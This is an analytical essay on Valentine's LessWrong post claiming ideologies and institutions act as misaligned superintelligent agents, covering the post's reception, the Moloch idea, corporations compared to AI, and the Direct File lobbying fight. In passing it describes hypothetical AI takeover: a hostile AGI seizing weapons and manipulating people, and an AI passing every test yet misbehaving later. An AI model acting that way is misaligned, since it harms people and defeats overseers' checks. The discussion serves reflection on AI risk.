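# "We're already in AI takeoff": Valentine's argument that ideologies and institutions are misaligned optimizers

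## The post, its author and the ideas it assumes

Valentine published the essay "We're already in AI takeoff" on 8 March 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on clear thinking. Valentine argues that the danger people fear from a future superintelligent machine already exists in another form, because ideologies, political movements and large institutions behave like living agents. In Valentine's view, these agents run on human minds much as a program runs on a computer. They are more intelligent than any one person, and most of them do not serve what humans care about. Valentine sees a superintelligent machine as the last stage of a process that began long before computers.

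The argument has five steps:

1. Ideologies and institutions compete for land, money, political power and above all human minds, and the competition makes them better at winning. Valentine calls such a thing an egregore (or sometimes a "hypercreature").
2. Several egregores are already superintelligent, and most do not serve human interests. People think and act on an egregore's behalf without noticing, which Valentine calls possession.
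3. Possession comes easily to a mind that is numb and out of touch with physical reality, so egregores gain from keeping people that way. People in such a state cannot look squarely at the danger from AI either.
4. Anyone who builds a powerful AI without first dealing with this will build it under an egregore's influence. Research that begins with the computer therefore begins at the endgame.
5. No individual can solve the problem of AI. Individuals can sort out their own minds, though, and so help better egregores to spread, and Valentine concludes that this is the work worth doing.

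### Valentine and CFAR's turn of 2016

The essay begins with an old disagreement inside CFAR, which Valentine helped to found in 2012 and left in 2018. In a LessWrong profile, Valentine describes actively trying to save the world for about a decade before CFAR was founded, and realising in 2020 that fear of the end of the world had affected Valentine "like an addictive drug". That history helps to explain why the essay, which takes AI risk seriously, treats desperation about it as part of the problem.

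CFAR had grown out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Some of CFAR's founders wanted it to be "cause-neutral", teaching people to think well and leaving them to decide what to work on. On 3 December, another co-founder, Anna Salamon (2016), announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would now concentrate on people tackling existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Salamon mainly had AI in mind.

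Salamon thought poor collective thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. CFAR would therefore try to improve individual and collective thinking within the fairly small groups already working on such risks. *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* lists the intended audience: AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to study how thinking works. The general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR still needed the revenue. The change was less abrupt than the announcement made it look, since CFAR's earliest workshops, in 2012, had included a class or two on AI safety, and specialised AI programmes had been running since about 2015.

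Some supporters objected at once. One workshop alumnus had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least seemed, separate from MIRI. In the comments on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, a donor who planned to stop giving argued that an organisation officially committed to AI risk would be constantly tempted to discover and teach only those methods of reasoning that led people to care about AI risk. Defenders replied that people who openly share a goal can rely on one another and plan together more easily. Salamon admitted in a footnote to having "goofed" in dealing with "Val and Julia", who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed this mostly on poor planning.

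Valentine opposed the turn. Valentine admits that the opposition came partly from bad motives, including a taste, unacknowledged at the time, for feeling victimised by people and institutions, but still thinks the underlying reason was sound. The essay's explanation of that reason starts from the "magic phrase" of the time. This is almost certainly a slogan that Salamon proposed in a discussion which Zolayvar (2016) had opened under the title *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. Salamon wrote there that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential ...", and added that the real idea was still hard to put clearly. Near the end of the essay, Valentine keeps only the first half of the slogan, writing "Ergo why I support rationality for its own sake, period."

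Despite their quarrel, Salamon and Valentine both believed that muddled thinking was holding back work on AI. Salamon concluded that CFAR should train the people doing that work. Valentine came to think that clear thinking had to spread more widely, and that tying it to saving the world would spoil it.

### Style and reception

Valentine warns early on that the piece will be "kind of punchy and under-justified", and offers more detail to anyone who asks. Paragraphs are often a single sentence, and the vocabulary mixes slang and software terms with talk of gods, summoning and possession. Valentine tends to give a quick example rather than evidence, and asks the reader to supply others. Valentine does much of the explaining in replies to comments.

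By 3 February 2025 the post had 144 points, LessWrong's tally of votes, and 119 comments. Among the twenty most recent posts on Valentine's page at that date, it ranked sixth by points and third by comments. The page lists no reviews of it from LessWrong's annual review, in which members reassess older posts, but five for "Here's the exit", which Valentine published eight months later. The thread contains plenty of disagreement, but more readers may have disliked the essay than it suggests, because the comments were subject to a strict moderation policy called "Reign of Terror". One commenter was nervous enough about the policy to move some doubts into a separate comment.

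Several readers disliked the language but accepted part of the content. One of them argued with Valentine about whether ideas really evolve, then decided that the remaining objection was mostly "to the aesthetic and some less-rigorous claims". In this commenter's plainer version, ideas can be infectious and can change what people do, so people should check their own heads for ideas whose effects they dislike. Before taking on a global problem with a handful of people, they should also see whether they can spread an idea that will bring them help. Another reader got nothing from Valentine's comparison with a terminal diagnosis, but accepted the point behind it after rewording it. But one commenter, who found egregores a useful abstraction, thought the right name for them was "god".

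The plain version is much easier to accept than the original. It is also weaker, because it doesn't cover superintelligence, and someone could agree with it completely and still think that AI researchers should carry on exactly as before.

### Terms from the study of AI risk

Most of the essay's technical words come from discussions of AI risk, and Valentine assumes that readers know them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a digital system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A superintelligence is far more capable than that. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong in 2009, calls a system that does this "Friendly" and one that doesn't "unFriendly".

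Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a "fast" takeoff think of days or months, and people who expect a "slow" one think of years or decades. These labels are loose enough that *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists them among the concepts that AI safety should rely on less. Some writers on LessWrong now say that takeoff in this ordinary sense has begun, because AI programs already speed up work in mathematics and programming. Valentine made a different claim eight months before the release of ChatGPT, using "AI" in the title to mean ideologies and institutions that run on people.

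The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except making more paperclips. If the thesis is right, AI safety researchers can't count on a sufficiently clever system to work out for itself what is good and do it. Valentine applies the thesis to institutions and argues that a corporation or a movement can be extremely capable and still aim at something that none of its members would choose.

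Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A school whose survival depends on its exam results will drill pupils for the exam, and the results will then be a worse measure of what the pupils know. Valentine thinks egregores exploit this weakness on purpose, by producing the signals that people have learned to trust.

A meme is a unit of culture that spreads by being copied from mind to mind, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a rule about whom to distrust. Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 by analogy with the gene, long before it came to mean a captioned picture. The concept is vague. A slogan is clearly a meme, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a religion is one meme or thousands. Valentine accepts this vagueness and describes an egregore as a self-preserving cluster of memes.

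### Where the word "egregore" comes from

The word "egregore" is much older than the theory and comes from a Greek adjective meaning "wakeful". In the Greek text of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish work outside most Bibles, the *egrēgoroi* are the Watchers, a class of angels. They were independent of humans and did not arise from any group. According to the French esoteric writer René Guénon, the nineteenth-century occultist Éliphas Lévi first applied the name to collective entities, relying on a mistaken derivation from the Latin *grex*, "flock". Lévi still had the Watchers in mind, and in 1868 he described egregores as fearsome creatures that trample people mercilessly because they do not know that people are there.

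Later esoteric writers settled on the idea of a group mind but disagreed about how independent it was. Many occultists treat an egregore as an entity that a group creates and that then acts by itself. Guénon, who preferred the term "collective entity", thought the collective was only an extension of its individual members and had nothing transcendent about it. Readers raise a non-magical version of the same disagreement when they ask whether Valentine's egregores are anything more than many people influencing one another.

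Rationalist writers, the loose community around LessWrong and related blogs, were using the word "egregore" in a secular sense before Valentine's post. *Ra*, an essay that introduces itself as speculative mythmaking, uses the name of the Egyptian sun god for the habit of idealising vague prestige and disliking clarity. The essay presents Ra as a flaw in people's intuitions about authority that affects institutions. It also warns that writers who define egregores in poetic language usually make them too broad, and says that Ra does not explain Nazism, terrorism or communist revolution. Valentine's post uses the term much more broadly, for communism, Nazism, belief in a flat Earth and the QAnon conspiracy theory, among other examples. It also counts the birth of science as an early Friendly egregore.

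### Moloch, and how Valentine's view differs

*Ra* names Moloch as one of its forerunners, and commenters on Valentine's post repeatedly mentioned Moloch too. Both refer to *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), one of the best-known essays in the rationalist community. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander uses it for competitive pressures that produce results none of the competitors want.

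One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farmer installs one, they each make $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. His waste costs every farm $1, including his own, so he makes $999 while the others make $699, and they notice the difference.

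The arrangement fails because each farmer earns more by switching off the filter. If *n* farms are running without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. A farmer who switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, a gain of $299 whatever the other farmers do. Once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had at the start. The remaining farmers still gain by switching off, so the process continues until all thousand farms are back at zero. No farmer is stupid or malicious, and each would prefer the clean lake.

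No one in the story wants the lake to be dirty, which is central to Alexander's use of the name Moloch. Alexander writes that nobody literally believes a demon causes such things, but that treating the system as an agent is useful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn’t an agent". A reader who looks for a villain finds only a thousand people responding to incentives, and understands the problem better as a result. Alexander is not consistent about this, since the essay ends with talk of killing God and defeating alien deities, but its examples don't depend on a deity.

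A later dialogue, *Meditations on Mot*, questions whether even the figurative use explains much. One speaker invents a god called Mot, who stands for lack of technology, and blames the world's problems on him. Another objects that this is far too sweeping, because some problems have particular causes, such as overregulation, and others are simply hard. The first speaker then asks why the same objections don't count against blaming everything on lack of coordination, or Moloch. This is also a good question for Valentine, who attributes both tax forms and world wars to egregores and so has to show what this adds to the ordinary explanation of each.

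Valentine argues that egregores really are agents. The essay denies that there is a "ghost in the machine" in either movements or people. If a person counts as an intelligent agent because of how the parts of a brain work together, then a movement can count as one because of how its members work together. Such an agent can respond to opposition, which a bad incentive cannot do. A binding agreement among the fish farmers to run their filters would solve Alexander's problem. In Valentine's account, however, an egregore that benefited from the polluted lake would notice the agreement and put people to work on breaking it.

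## How ideologies and institutions are said to act as agents

### Selection, possession and stupefaction

Egregores compete mainly for human minds, because a meme that nobody holds can't gain anything else. Valentine thinks the internet has made this competition far more intense but doesn't explain how. Presumably this is because a slogan can now reach millions of people in a day, so people try many more variants and drop the weak ones sooner. In a reply to a commenter, Valentine gives the example of "Silence is violence", a phrase that emerged within the Black Lives Matter movement. Valentine thinks it spread because it was evocative and helped the movement deal with opposition. The phrase leaves no neutral position, since it implies that anyone who stays out of the argument is on the wrong side.

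A meme that wins someone's attention can then shape their identity. Valentine argues that people have a mental image of themselves, and that the instincts that evolved to keep the body alive start protecting this image instead. Someone who thinks of themselves as a loyal party member will then react to criticism of the party as if it were a physical threat. Valentine describes this as possession and saw a lot of it during the pandemic, when friendships broke up over competing memes. The examples include both conspiracy theorists who thought someone had planned the outbreak and people who trusted the authorities even when official statements were contradictory. Valentine compares the situation to an early idea for the film *The Matrix*, in which the machines used human brains as processors.

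Stupefaction makes all this easier. Valentine connects the word "stupid" with "stunned" and says that the condition has almost nothing to do with measured intelligence. A stupefied person has lost touch with practical questions, such as how to fix the plumbing or why the social distancing rule was six feet. They think instead about what they are supposed to say and how to avoid blame. They will accept a new rule as readily as the old one because they never knew the reason for either.

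Valentine thinks stupefaction is partly accidental. Advertisements wear down people's sense of their own worth, but no single egregore is responsible, because each advertiser only wants to sell its product. Many egregores benefit from an audience that feels inadequate, so they all add to that feeling. Valentine calls this an inverse tragedy of the commons. This process doesn't require an agent, and Alexander's Moloch would explain it just as well.

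Valentine calls the other part "intentional", in quotation marks. When people begin to see clearly, an egregore that depends on stupefaction "notices" and evolves defences. Possessed people then use their intelligence to dismiss whatever threatens the egregore, and Valentine thinks this is why arguments about the danger from AI get so little serious support. This claim is much stronger than the one about advertising. It is also harder to check, because an outside observer couldn't distinguish someone who had studied those arguments and found them weak from someone an egregore had recruited to attack them.

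### When the word "agent" is useful

Valentine denies that there is a ghost in the machine. This answers the objection that a movement has no soul, but it doesn't show that a movement is an agent. A traffic jam also consists of people affecting one another, and attributing goals to it doesn't help anyone understand it.

In August 2022, five months after the essay, Valentine asked LessWrong for help with the concept of an agent. *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* (2022) starts from the view that only physics is fundamental and that everything else, including agents, is an abstraction. But an abstraction exists for somebody, who is presumably an agent, so the definition seems circular. One commenter replied that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had worked on the problem a great deal and that nobody had a crisp answer. This weakens the essay's case for calling movements agents,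 because without a settled definition it is hard to know which movements qualify.

Another reply suggested a practical approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which people treat something as though it had beliefs and goals if that helps them predict it better. On this view, there is no further fact about whether it is an agent. A chess computer's calculations have almost nothing in common with human thought, yet someone who assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can rule out most of its possible moves. A third respondent suggested a stricter test, under which a system is goal-driven if it would have found another route to the same result had something blocked the first one.

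Companies meet these standards fairly well. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, concludes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that treating a corporation as an agent is "reasonably productive", because corporations make decisions and act to achieve goals. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), however, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the stance falls further short of what AI alignment needs than jbkjr had allowed. For Valentine's purposes, the test is whether attributing goals to an egregore lets us predict anything that we couldn't predict from the people and their incentives.

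### The tax-filing example

The essay's example is the income tax return, which Americans have to file every year although the technology exists to make filing nearly effortless. Valentine accepts that lobbying is the reason, but says that "lobbying" names only the action and not the intelligence behind it, which would deliberately oppose anyone who tried to change the system. Valentine doesn't think a villain is behind it, because if the head of TurboTax, the best-selling tax software, stopped serving the company's interests, somebody else would soon have the job.

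Two years later, in 2024, the government did try to change the system when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched Direct File, a free website for filing returns directly with the government. According to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS estimated that 19 million taxpayers in 12 states could use the pilot, and more than 32 million in 25 states the year after. The number who used it rose from 140,803 to 296,531, according to Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of*. In July 2025 Congress set aside $15 million for a study of how to replace the service. That October, the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) recommended going back to Free File, an older partnership in which private companies offer free filing. The IRS then suspended Direct File.

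The industry had long fought the idea. Money Digest, citing the Associated Press, reports that the companies spent more than $39 million lobbying Congress about free filing between 2006 and 2023. A Fortune article in JBizNews' *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000* (2026) partly attributes the end of Direct File to more than $103 million of federal lobbying. Free File had reached only about 3% of eligible people, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File won’t happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025), and some member companies had steered customers towards paid products.

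People also had ordinary reasons to oppose Direct File. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) reports that the service cost $41 million in its last season and that about 1% of eligible people used it. That comes to roughly $138 a return, not counting help from other parts of the agency. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving low use as a reason for closing it and saying that the private sector could do better. Given Free File's own record, low use also counts against that program, which the Treasury preferred, and Direct File had more than doubled its users in a year. But someone could have opposed Direct File because of its cost without being under anyone's influence.

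Valentine was right that an attempt at reform would meet organised opposition and that removing one executive wouldn't end it, but the usual account of lobbying by concentrated interests predicts both without an egregore. A few companies would lose a lot of revenue, so they pay for lobbyists year after year. Taxpayers rarely campaign because each stands to gain only a few hours and perhaps a hundred dollars. Shareholders can replace a chief executive who gives the revenue away. With this explanation, we can identify who acted, what they spent and why, and where a reformer might push back.

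Valentine's term "egregore" might be more useful for explaining the opponents who had no money at stake. Smith and Zucker (2026), in *Reviving Direct File*, blame "special interests and anti-government ideologues", and lobbying explains the special interests better than the ideologues. The word "ideology" already covers people who dislike government services on principle, and it leaves open whether they have good reasons. Valentine could say that a corporate egregore and an ideological one were on the same side, but to add anything, the egregore theory would need a prediction of its own, for instance that the opposition would outlast the industry's interest in it.

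That seems a long way off. In October 2026 Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, relaunched a service with free federal filing and a flat $15 fee for state returns (Bramwell, 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). People who choose it no longer pay a federal fee, but they still file through Intuit. A month later, in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* (2026), the public policy scholar Don Moynihan called for the government to bring back its own service.

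### Can memes evolve complex defences?

One commenter doubted that memes could evolve anything as complicated as Valentine describes, because they mutate too fast. Rapid mutation produces novelty, but it also breaks things that already work, which leaves selection very little to build on. If a doctrine has ten essential parts, and each has a 95% chance of surviving a retelling, the whole doctrine survives one retelling about 60% of the time and ten retellings less than 1% of the time.

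The commenter was relying on Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Yudkowsky starts from an equation by the population geneticist George Price:

change in the average trait = covariance (relative fitness, trait)

If taller animals leave more offspring than shorter ones, and height is heritable, the average height rises by the covariance between height and reproduction. Competition between things that copy themselves is not enough for selection to build complex machinery. A trait must also keep affecting reproduction over many generations, and descendants must resemble their distant ancestors. DNA meets this requirement because it is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters. A gene with a 3% advantage then has time to spread over 768 generations, after which a second gene that depends on it can arise.

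Corporations don't pass on their traits nearly faithfully enough for selection to build up complicated features. A spin-off may share some of its parent's character, but much of that character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied into the new firm. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, which Yudkowsky compares to short-lived stars disappearing from the sky, but the durable firms that survive don't pass on their durability. He concludes that people design the complicated features of corporations and that selection adds only a little afterwards.

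Valentine replied that cultural evolution matters precisely because it is fast, outpacing biological evolution just as biological evolution outpaces changes in rocks and stars. Valentine also said that memetic evolution had produced civilisation, social movements, the Crusades and the Nazis. The commenter agreed that some memes had been extremely powerful but suspected that the process was closer to random drift than evolution, then decided that the mechanism might not matter.

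The mechanism doesn't matter for the milder version of Valentine's view. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single step of selection can have dramatic effects, as when one self-copying machine loses its off switch. A single step may also be enough to produce a catchy slogan. Some cultural traditions are also copied fairly accurately, since followers of a religion with a written scripture can return to a fixed text. But the mechanism matters a great deal for the "intentional" defences. If movements get their clever tactics from clever members, the intelligence belongs to those members, and there is less reason to credit the egregore with any of its own.

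The same commenter asked whether an egregore thinks separately in each believer's head or across believers' conversations. Both answers have problems, because a copy inside one head has only that head to think with, and a mind made of conversations would be very slow. Valentine answered "Both" and said that the question assumed an essence that either is or isn't in someone. Valentine said that Black Lives Matter lives in its supporters, on web pages and billboards, in Hollywood films, and even in its opponents, who repeat its claims in order to reject them. Valentine added that biologists studied life before they could define it, and that the study of egregores is now at a stage like that of biology after Darwin but before the discovery of DNA's structure.

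That explains where the movement's ideas are stored, but not where anything weighs up options and picks one, as an agent must. Aleksi Liimatainen, another LessWrong writer, makes a more definite proposal. Liimatainen argues that any network of agents learns roughly as a brain does, by strengthening whichever connections between its members prove useful. A group could then come to know things that no member knows, and Liimatainen thinks "agentic entities of unknown capability" may already exist as a result. Yet Liimatainen avoids the word "egregore", partly because some people use it only for parasites that damage their hosts' independence. A network probably learns best when its members think for themselves, so an egregore that stopped them from doing so would weaken its own ability to learn.

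### Why people stay

Several commenters accepted that movements shape what people think but explained this without the idea of possession. One described communism, Nazism and QAnon as alliances, or something like them. On this account, nobody can achieve much alone, so people rely on others to gather information, do specialised jobs and lead, which requires trust, above all in the leaders. Valentine's position is closer to this than it sounds, since the essay roughly defines egregores as "attempted solutions to coordination problems". The two views disagree about whether members are using the movement or it is using them. If a movement is an alliance, members would start to leave when its leaders betray them or it stops being useful, whereas members it had possessed would stay and find excuses.

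Plenty of people do stay in a movement and find excuses, but another commenter thought that this too has an ordinary explanation, which is that they think the movement is good for them. The commenter also quoted a claim that brainwashing, as most people imagine it, barely works. Ordinary people arguing with someone who believes the Earth is flat often reason badly and refuse to concede anything, because they can't prove that the Earth is round and are taking it on trust. Trusting the consensus is still the right policy for them. A preacher who won't listen to an atheist may likewise be protecting the only life he knows how to live.

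A commenter who had learned much of this model from Valentine agreed in part. In their version, an egregore works through emotional strategies that meet some need, and the person judges the value of those strategies unconsciously. On this view, "possession" is a fair if imperfect word, because people are often wrong about why they believe what they do. The commenter had seen people deal with an old emotional wound in therapy and then find, to their surprise, that political arguments no longer upset them. This account is plausible, but it moves the explanation back into the individual, because the need and the strategy both belong to the person and the movement merely happens to fit them.

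The most useful objection was that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting public events, have excellent judgement even though they read more news than most people and spend a lot of time online. If information from the internet stupefied people, their judgement should be poor. The commenter who raised this called it only weak evidence against the theory, and Valentine welcomed the example. Forecasters find out when they are wrong because each forecast either comes true or doesn't, much as a basketball player can see whether the ball went in. Astrologers also practise a skill, but their predictions are too vague to be proved wrong, and Valentine thinks they end up optimising for whether people believe them.

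This reply improves the theory by making it more specific. In this version, exposure to memes does little harm to people who get clear feedback, but a lot of harm to people who don't. This could be tested, because the same person should reason well about questions with a definite answer and badly about questions without one. But the lack of feedback would explain that result whether or not an egregore was involved.

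### Corporations as slow AIs

Even if some institutions are agents, they may not be superintelligent. The comparison between companies and AI is older than Valentine's essay. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described corporations as artificial creatures that already act as intelligent agents in society. Two science fiction writers popularized the idea in 2017.

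One was Charles Stross, who told a conference of hackers in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of his talk, observes that companies have various official purposes, from making cars to selling insurance, but all need revenue to survive, as a mammal needs to breathe. A company may get revenue by making a better product, or it may change the rules by lobbying or by filling the regulator's offices with people from the industry. Employees are replaceable, like cells in a body, and so are chief executives who harm the firm, a point Valentine also makes about the head of TurboTax.

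The other was Ted Chiang, who in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang wondered why such a clever machine would never stop to ask whether this was a good idea, then realised that corporations don't either. The people in charge can ask, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang concluded that fears of superintelligent AI reveal how technology executives think and don't point to a real threat. Stross also dismissed the idea of runaway machine intelligence. Valentine draws nearly the same comparison but takes the danger from machines seriously.

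In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander accepted that companies and AI systems can both pursue a goal while ignoring what people value. Facebook's employees, for example, know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to using the resemblance as evidence against AI risk. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argued, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

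Yudkowsky's objection, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, bears more directly on Valentine's argument because it concerns what corporations can do. They are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to let its strongest player choose the moves. Yudkowsky argues that strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. They also don't think faster than people, because adding people doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. And they don't pursue their goals without limit. An executive who fears prison may refuse to do something that would profit the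 firm, and even tobacco companies employ people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any human group so far.

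Most movements are less organised than Boeing, so these objections apply to them with more force. Valentine concedes some of this in the comments, writing that unFriendly egregores "have very little foresight" because they have to plan with stupefied minds, which is hard to reconcile with calling them superintelligent. The claim of superintelligence is more defensible if it covers only persuasion, because many people can share that work, as they can the work of designing an airliner. Millions of supporters can each try out a phrase and repeat the ones that catch on, so a movement may well find better slogans than any single propagandist could. But recognising a threat and preparing a defence against it require strategy, and Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a movement will be no better at strategy than its ablest members.

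## Why the post says AI alignment depends on culture

Valentine doesn't expect an egregore to turn into a digital superintelligence. The connection is less direct. Egregores influence the companies and governments that will build one, and Valentine thinks people can't expect a safe machine from builders who serve something other than human interests. Valentine makes this argument in pieces, some of them in replies to comments. Put in order, they are:

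1. A hostile AGI would destroy humanity by gaining control of things like nuclear weapons and by manipulating people into working for it. UnFriendly egregores already do both.
2. These egregores have little foresight. They know no better than people do how to make an AGI serve them, but they are good at getting one built.
3. For now, egregores need human minds, so people have some influence over them. That influence ends once intelligence can run without humans.
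4. Aligning an AGI before then takes more coordination than any individual can manage.
5. Anything that coordinates people on that scale is itself an egregore, and most egregores are unFriendly.
6. A Friendly egregore therefore has to come first, and whether one can emerge depends on the culture.

The post's conclusion depends on its two claims about coordination, because only they give a reason to put culture ahead of research. Someone who accepts only the claims about weapons, foresight and lost influence will think the situation urgent, but might decide that technical researchers should work faster.

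Valentine supports the claim that alignment is too big for individuals by comparing its mathematics to the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Valentine calls both "literally superhuman". But proving the theorem didn't take a mass movement. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand cases. One commenter imagined a similar approach to AI, in which a handful of programmers protect themselves from viral ideas, solve alignment and let the resulting AI fix everything else. These programmers might find the solution alone, but they couldn't stop a rival from releasing an unsafe system first, so they would need many other people to adopt it.

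Whatever coordinates those people also might not need to be Friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and Valentine would hardly call either state a Friendly egregore. But doctors could tell whether smallpox was gone. An AI system might pass every test and still behave badly later, and a company eager to release it would be tempted to stop testing. Valentine's premise is most convincing for work like AI alignment, where the results are hard to check.

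Valentine says that most egregores are unFriendly "for exactly the same reason" that most AGIs would be. For AGIs, the reason is roughly that few of the many possible goals include human welfare. But egregores have to attract and keep people. If Valentine is right that they depend on human minds, the ones that ruin their hosts should tend to lose members to the ones that don't, although an egregore can evidently thrive when its members are merely miserable. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that harsh competition produced human kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Millidge thinks this requires certain conditions, including roughly equal power and a memory of who cheated, and isn't sure that AI systems will meet them. One commenter replied that machines might cooperate very well with one another and leave humans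 out. That worry applies less to egregores because they still need people.

### What "takeoff" means here

The debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over the speed of takeoff was about computers. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden change. They disagree about how much AI will transform the world before superintelligence arrives, but both expect AI to speed up the development of better AI.

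In Valentine's version of takeoff, the improvement comes from competition between egregores, and Valentine offers no measure of it comparable to Christiano's. A takeoff of this kind could have been running since the first organised religions, so we can infer little from "already" in the essay's title about how near the end is. The urgency comes from ordinary forecasts about AGI. Valentine compares AGI to a "memetic nuke" that some egregore will build without realising that it will burn everything, including the egregore.

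### Does it matter who builds the machine?

A commenter argued that a misaligned AGI probably wouldn't continue any existing ideology. It would have some new goal, such as making vast numbers of paperclips, that no popular movement supports. Another reader suggested that paperwork, slot machines and reality television are already paperclips in a sense, because people put enormous effort into them without caring much about the result. A further reply said this missed the point. Even if egregores waste human effort, reforming them would change an AGI's goals only if the two were related, and this commenter thought they clearly weren't.

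Valentine agreed that an AGI might want something no current egregore wants, but said that what matters is whether current egregores will create it, and that they are far better than individuals at making AGI "accidentally". Companies are trying to build AGI on purpose, so the accident is presumably that nobody will have settled what the finished system should want. Another commenter's comparison with nuclear weapons supports Valentine's argument. On this account, the world avoided total nuclear war because the American government of 1945 was reasonably aligned with what people wanted, and the skill of the weapons engineers had little to do with it. The outcome would have been much worse if the Nazis had built the bomb first.

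This argument is sensible but more modest than the essay's. In it, culture affects who builds an AGI, how soon and how carefully, but doesn't determine the AGI's goals. Most people working on AI policy already believe culture has these effects. They usually conclude that governments should change the companies' incentives, not that everyone involved must first be free of possession.

Valentine also wrote in the comments that "memetic forces precede AGI". One critic found this meaningless, because such forces precede everything people make. For example, somebody invented the personal computer because people wanted one and lived in a culture that encouraged inventors.

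A few days later another commenter tried to explain what Valentine meant by sorting choices according to scale, and Valentine replied, "I feel seen." In the commenter's examples, individuals can decide what to have for lunch, and a vegan whose life depended on eating a steak could eat it. A voter whose life depended on an unlikely candidate becoming president would almost certainly die, although a popular movement might change the result. Even a movement can't decide whether people eat at all, because one that told its members to stop eating would soon have no members. The commenter took Valentine to be saying that aligning an AGI is like electing a president, in that a few people in a basement can't do it unless the culture supports them, just as nobody could run an openly gay cannabis dispensary in Saudi Arabia.

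On this reading, the claim is no longer trivial, but it may be wrong. Electing a president takes tens of millions of votes because the rules require them, but no rule requires that many people for a discovery. Getting every AI company in the world to use an expensive safety method, however, is much more like an election.

### Can technical thinking avoid ideology?

Valentine asks who is aligning the AGI, and to what. If egregores have shaped a researcher's sense of self since childhood, Valentine thinks they will also shape that researcher's idea of alignment.

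One commenter doubted that alignment depends on culture, because much of the work is technical. A researcher can ask what kind of value system the brain has, or what a machine would need in order to understand it, without taking a position on any particular value. Politics sometimes distorts views on technical questions, but it tends to affect the public more than experts. Climate researchers, for example, agree about climate change far more than the public does. The commenter also imagined an AI that detected and removed irrational ideologies. Believers might happily help build it, since each would expect it to confirm that their own ideology was the rational one.

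Another reader thought this plan would fail. Anyone clever enough to see that the machine might take away a cherished belief would start defending the belief, because the egregore uses the same brain. The first commenter replied that nobody could then reason their way out of an ideology, which people plainly do. This is a good answer, and Valentine's advice depends on it being right, because people who couldn't outthink an egregore couldn't follow the advice.

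Valentine's own reply was more philosophical. To treat alignment as a technical problem, researchers have to picture an AI, "human values" and some process connecting them. They are then looking at human values from outside, as if those values were separate from themselves. Valentine thinks Goodhart's law applies here, because the AI will optimise their picture of human values instead of the values themselves. Another commenter gave an example that partly illustrates the drawbacks of detachment. A doctor treating a close relative may panic and do something useless, but may also know whether the patient will keep up with physical therapy, and so make a better decision about surgery than the studies alone would support.

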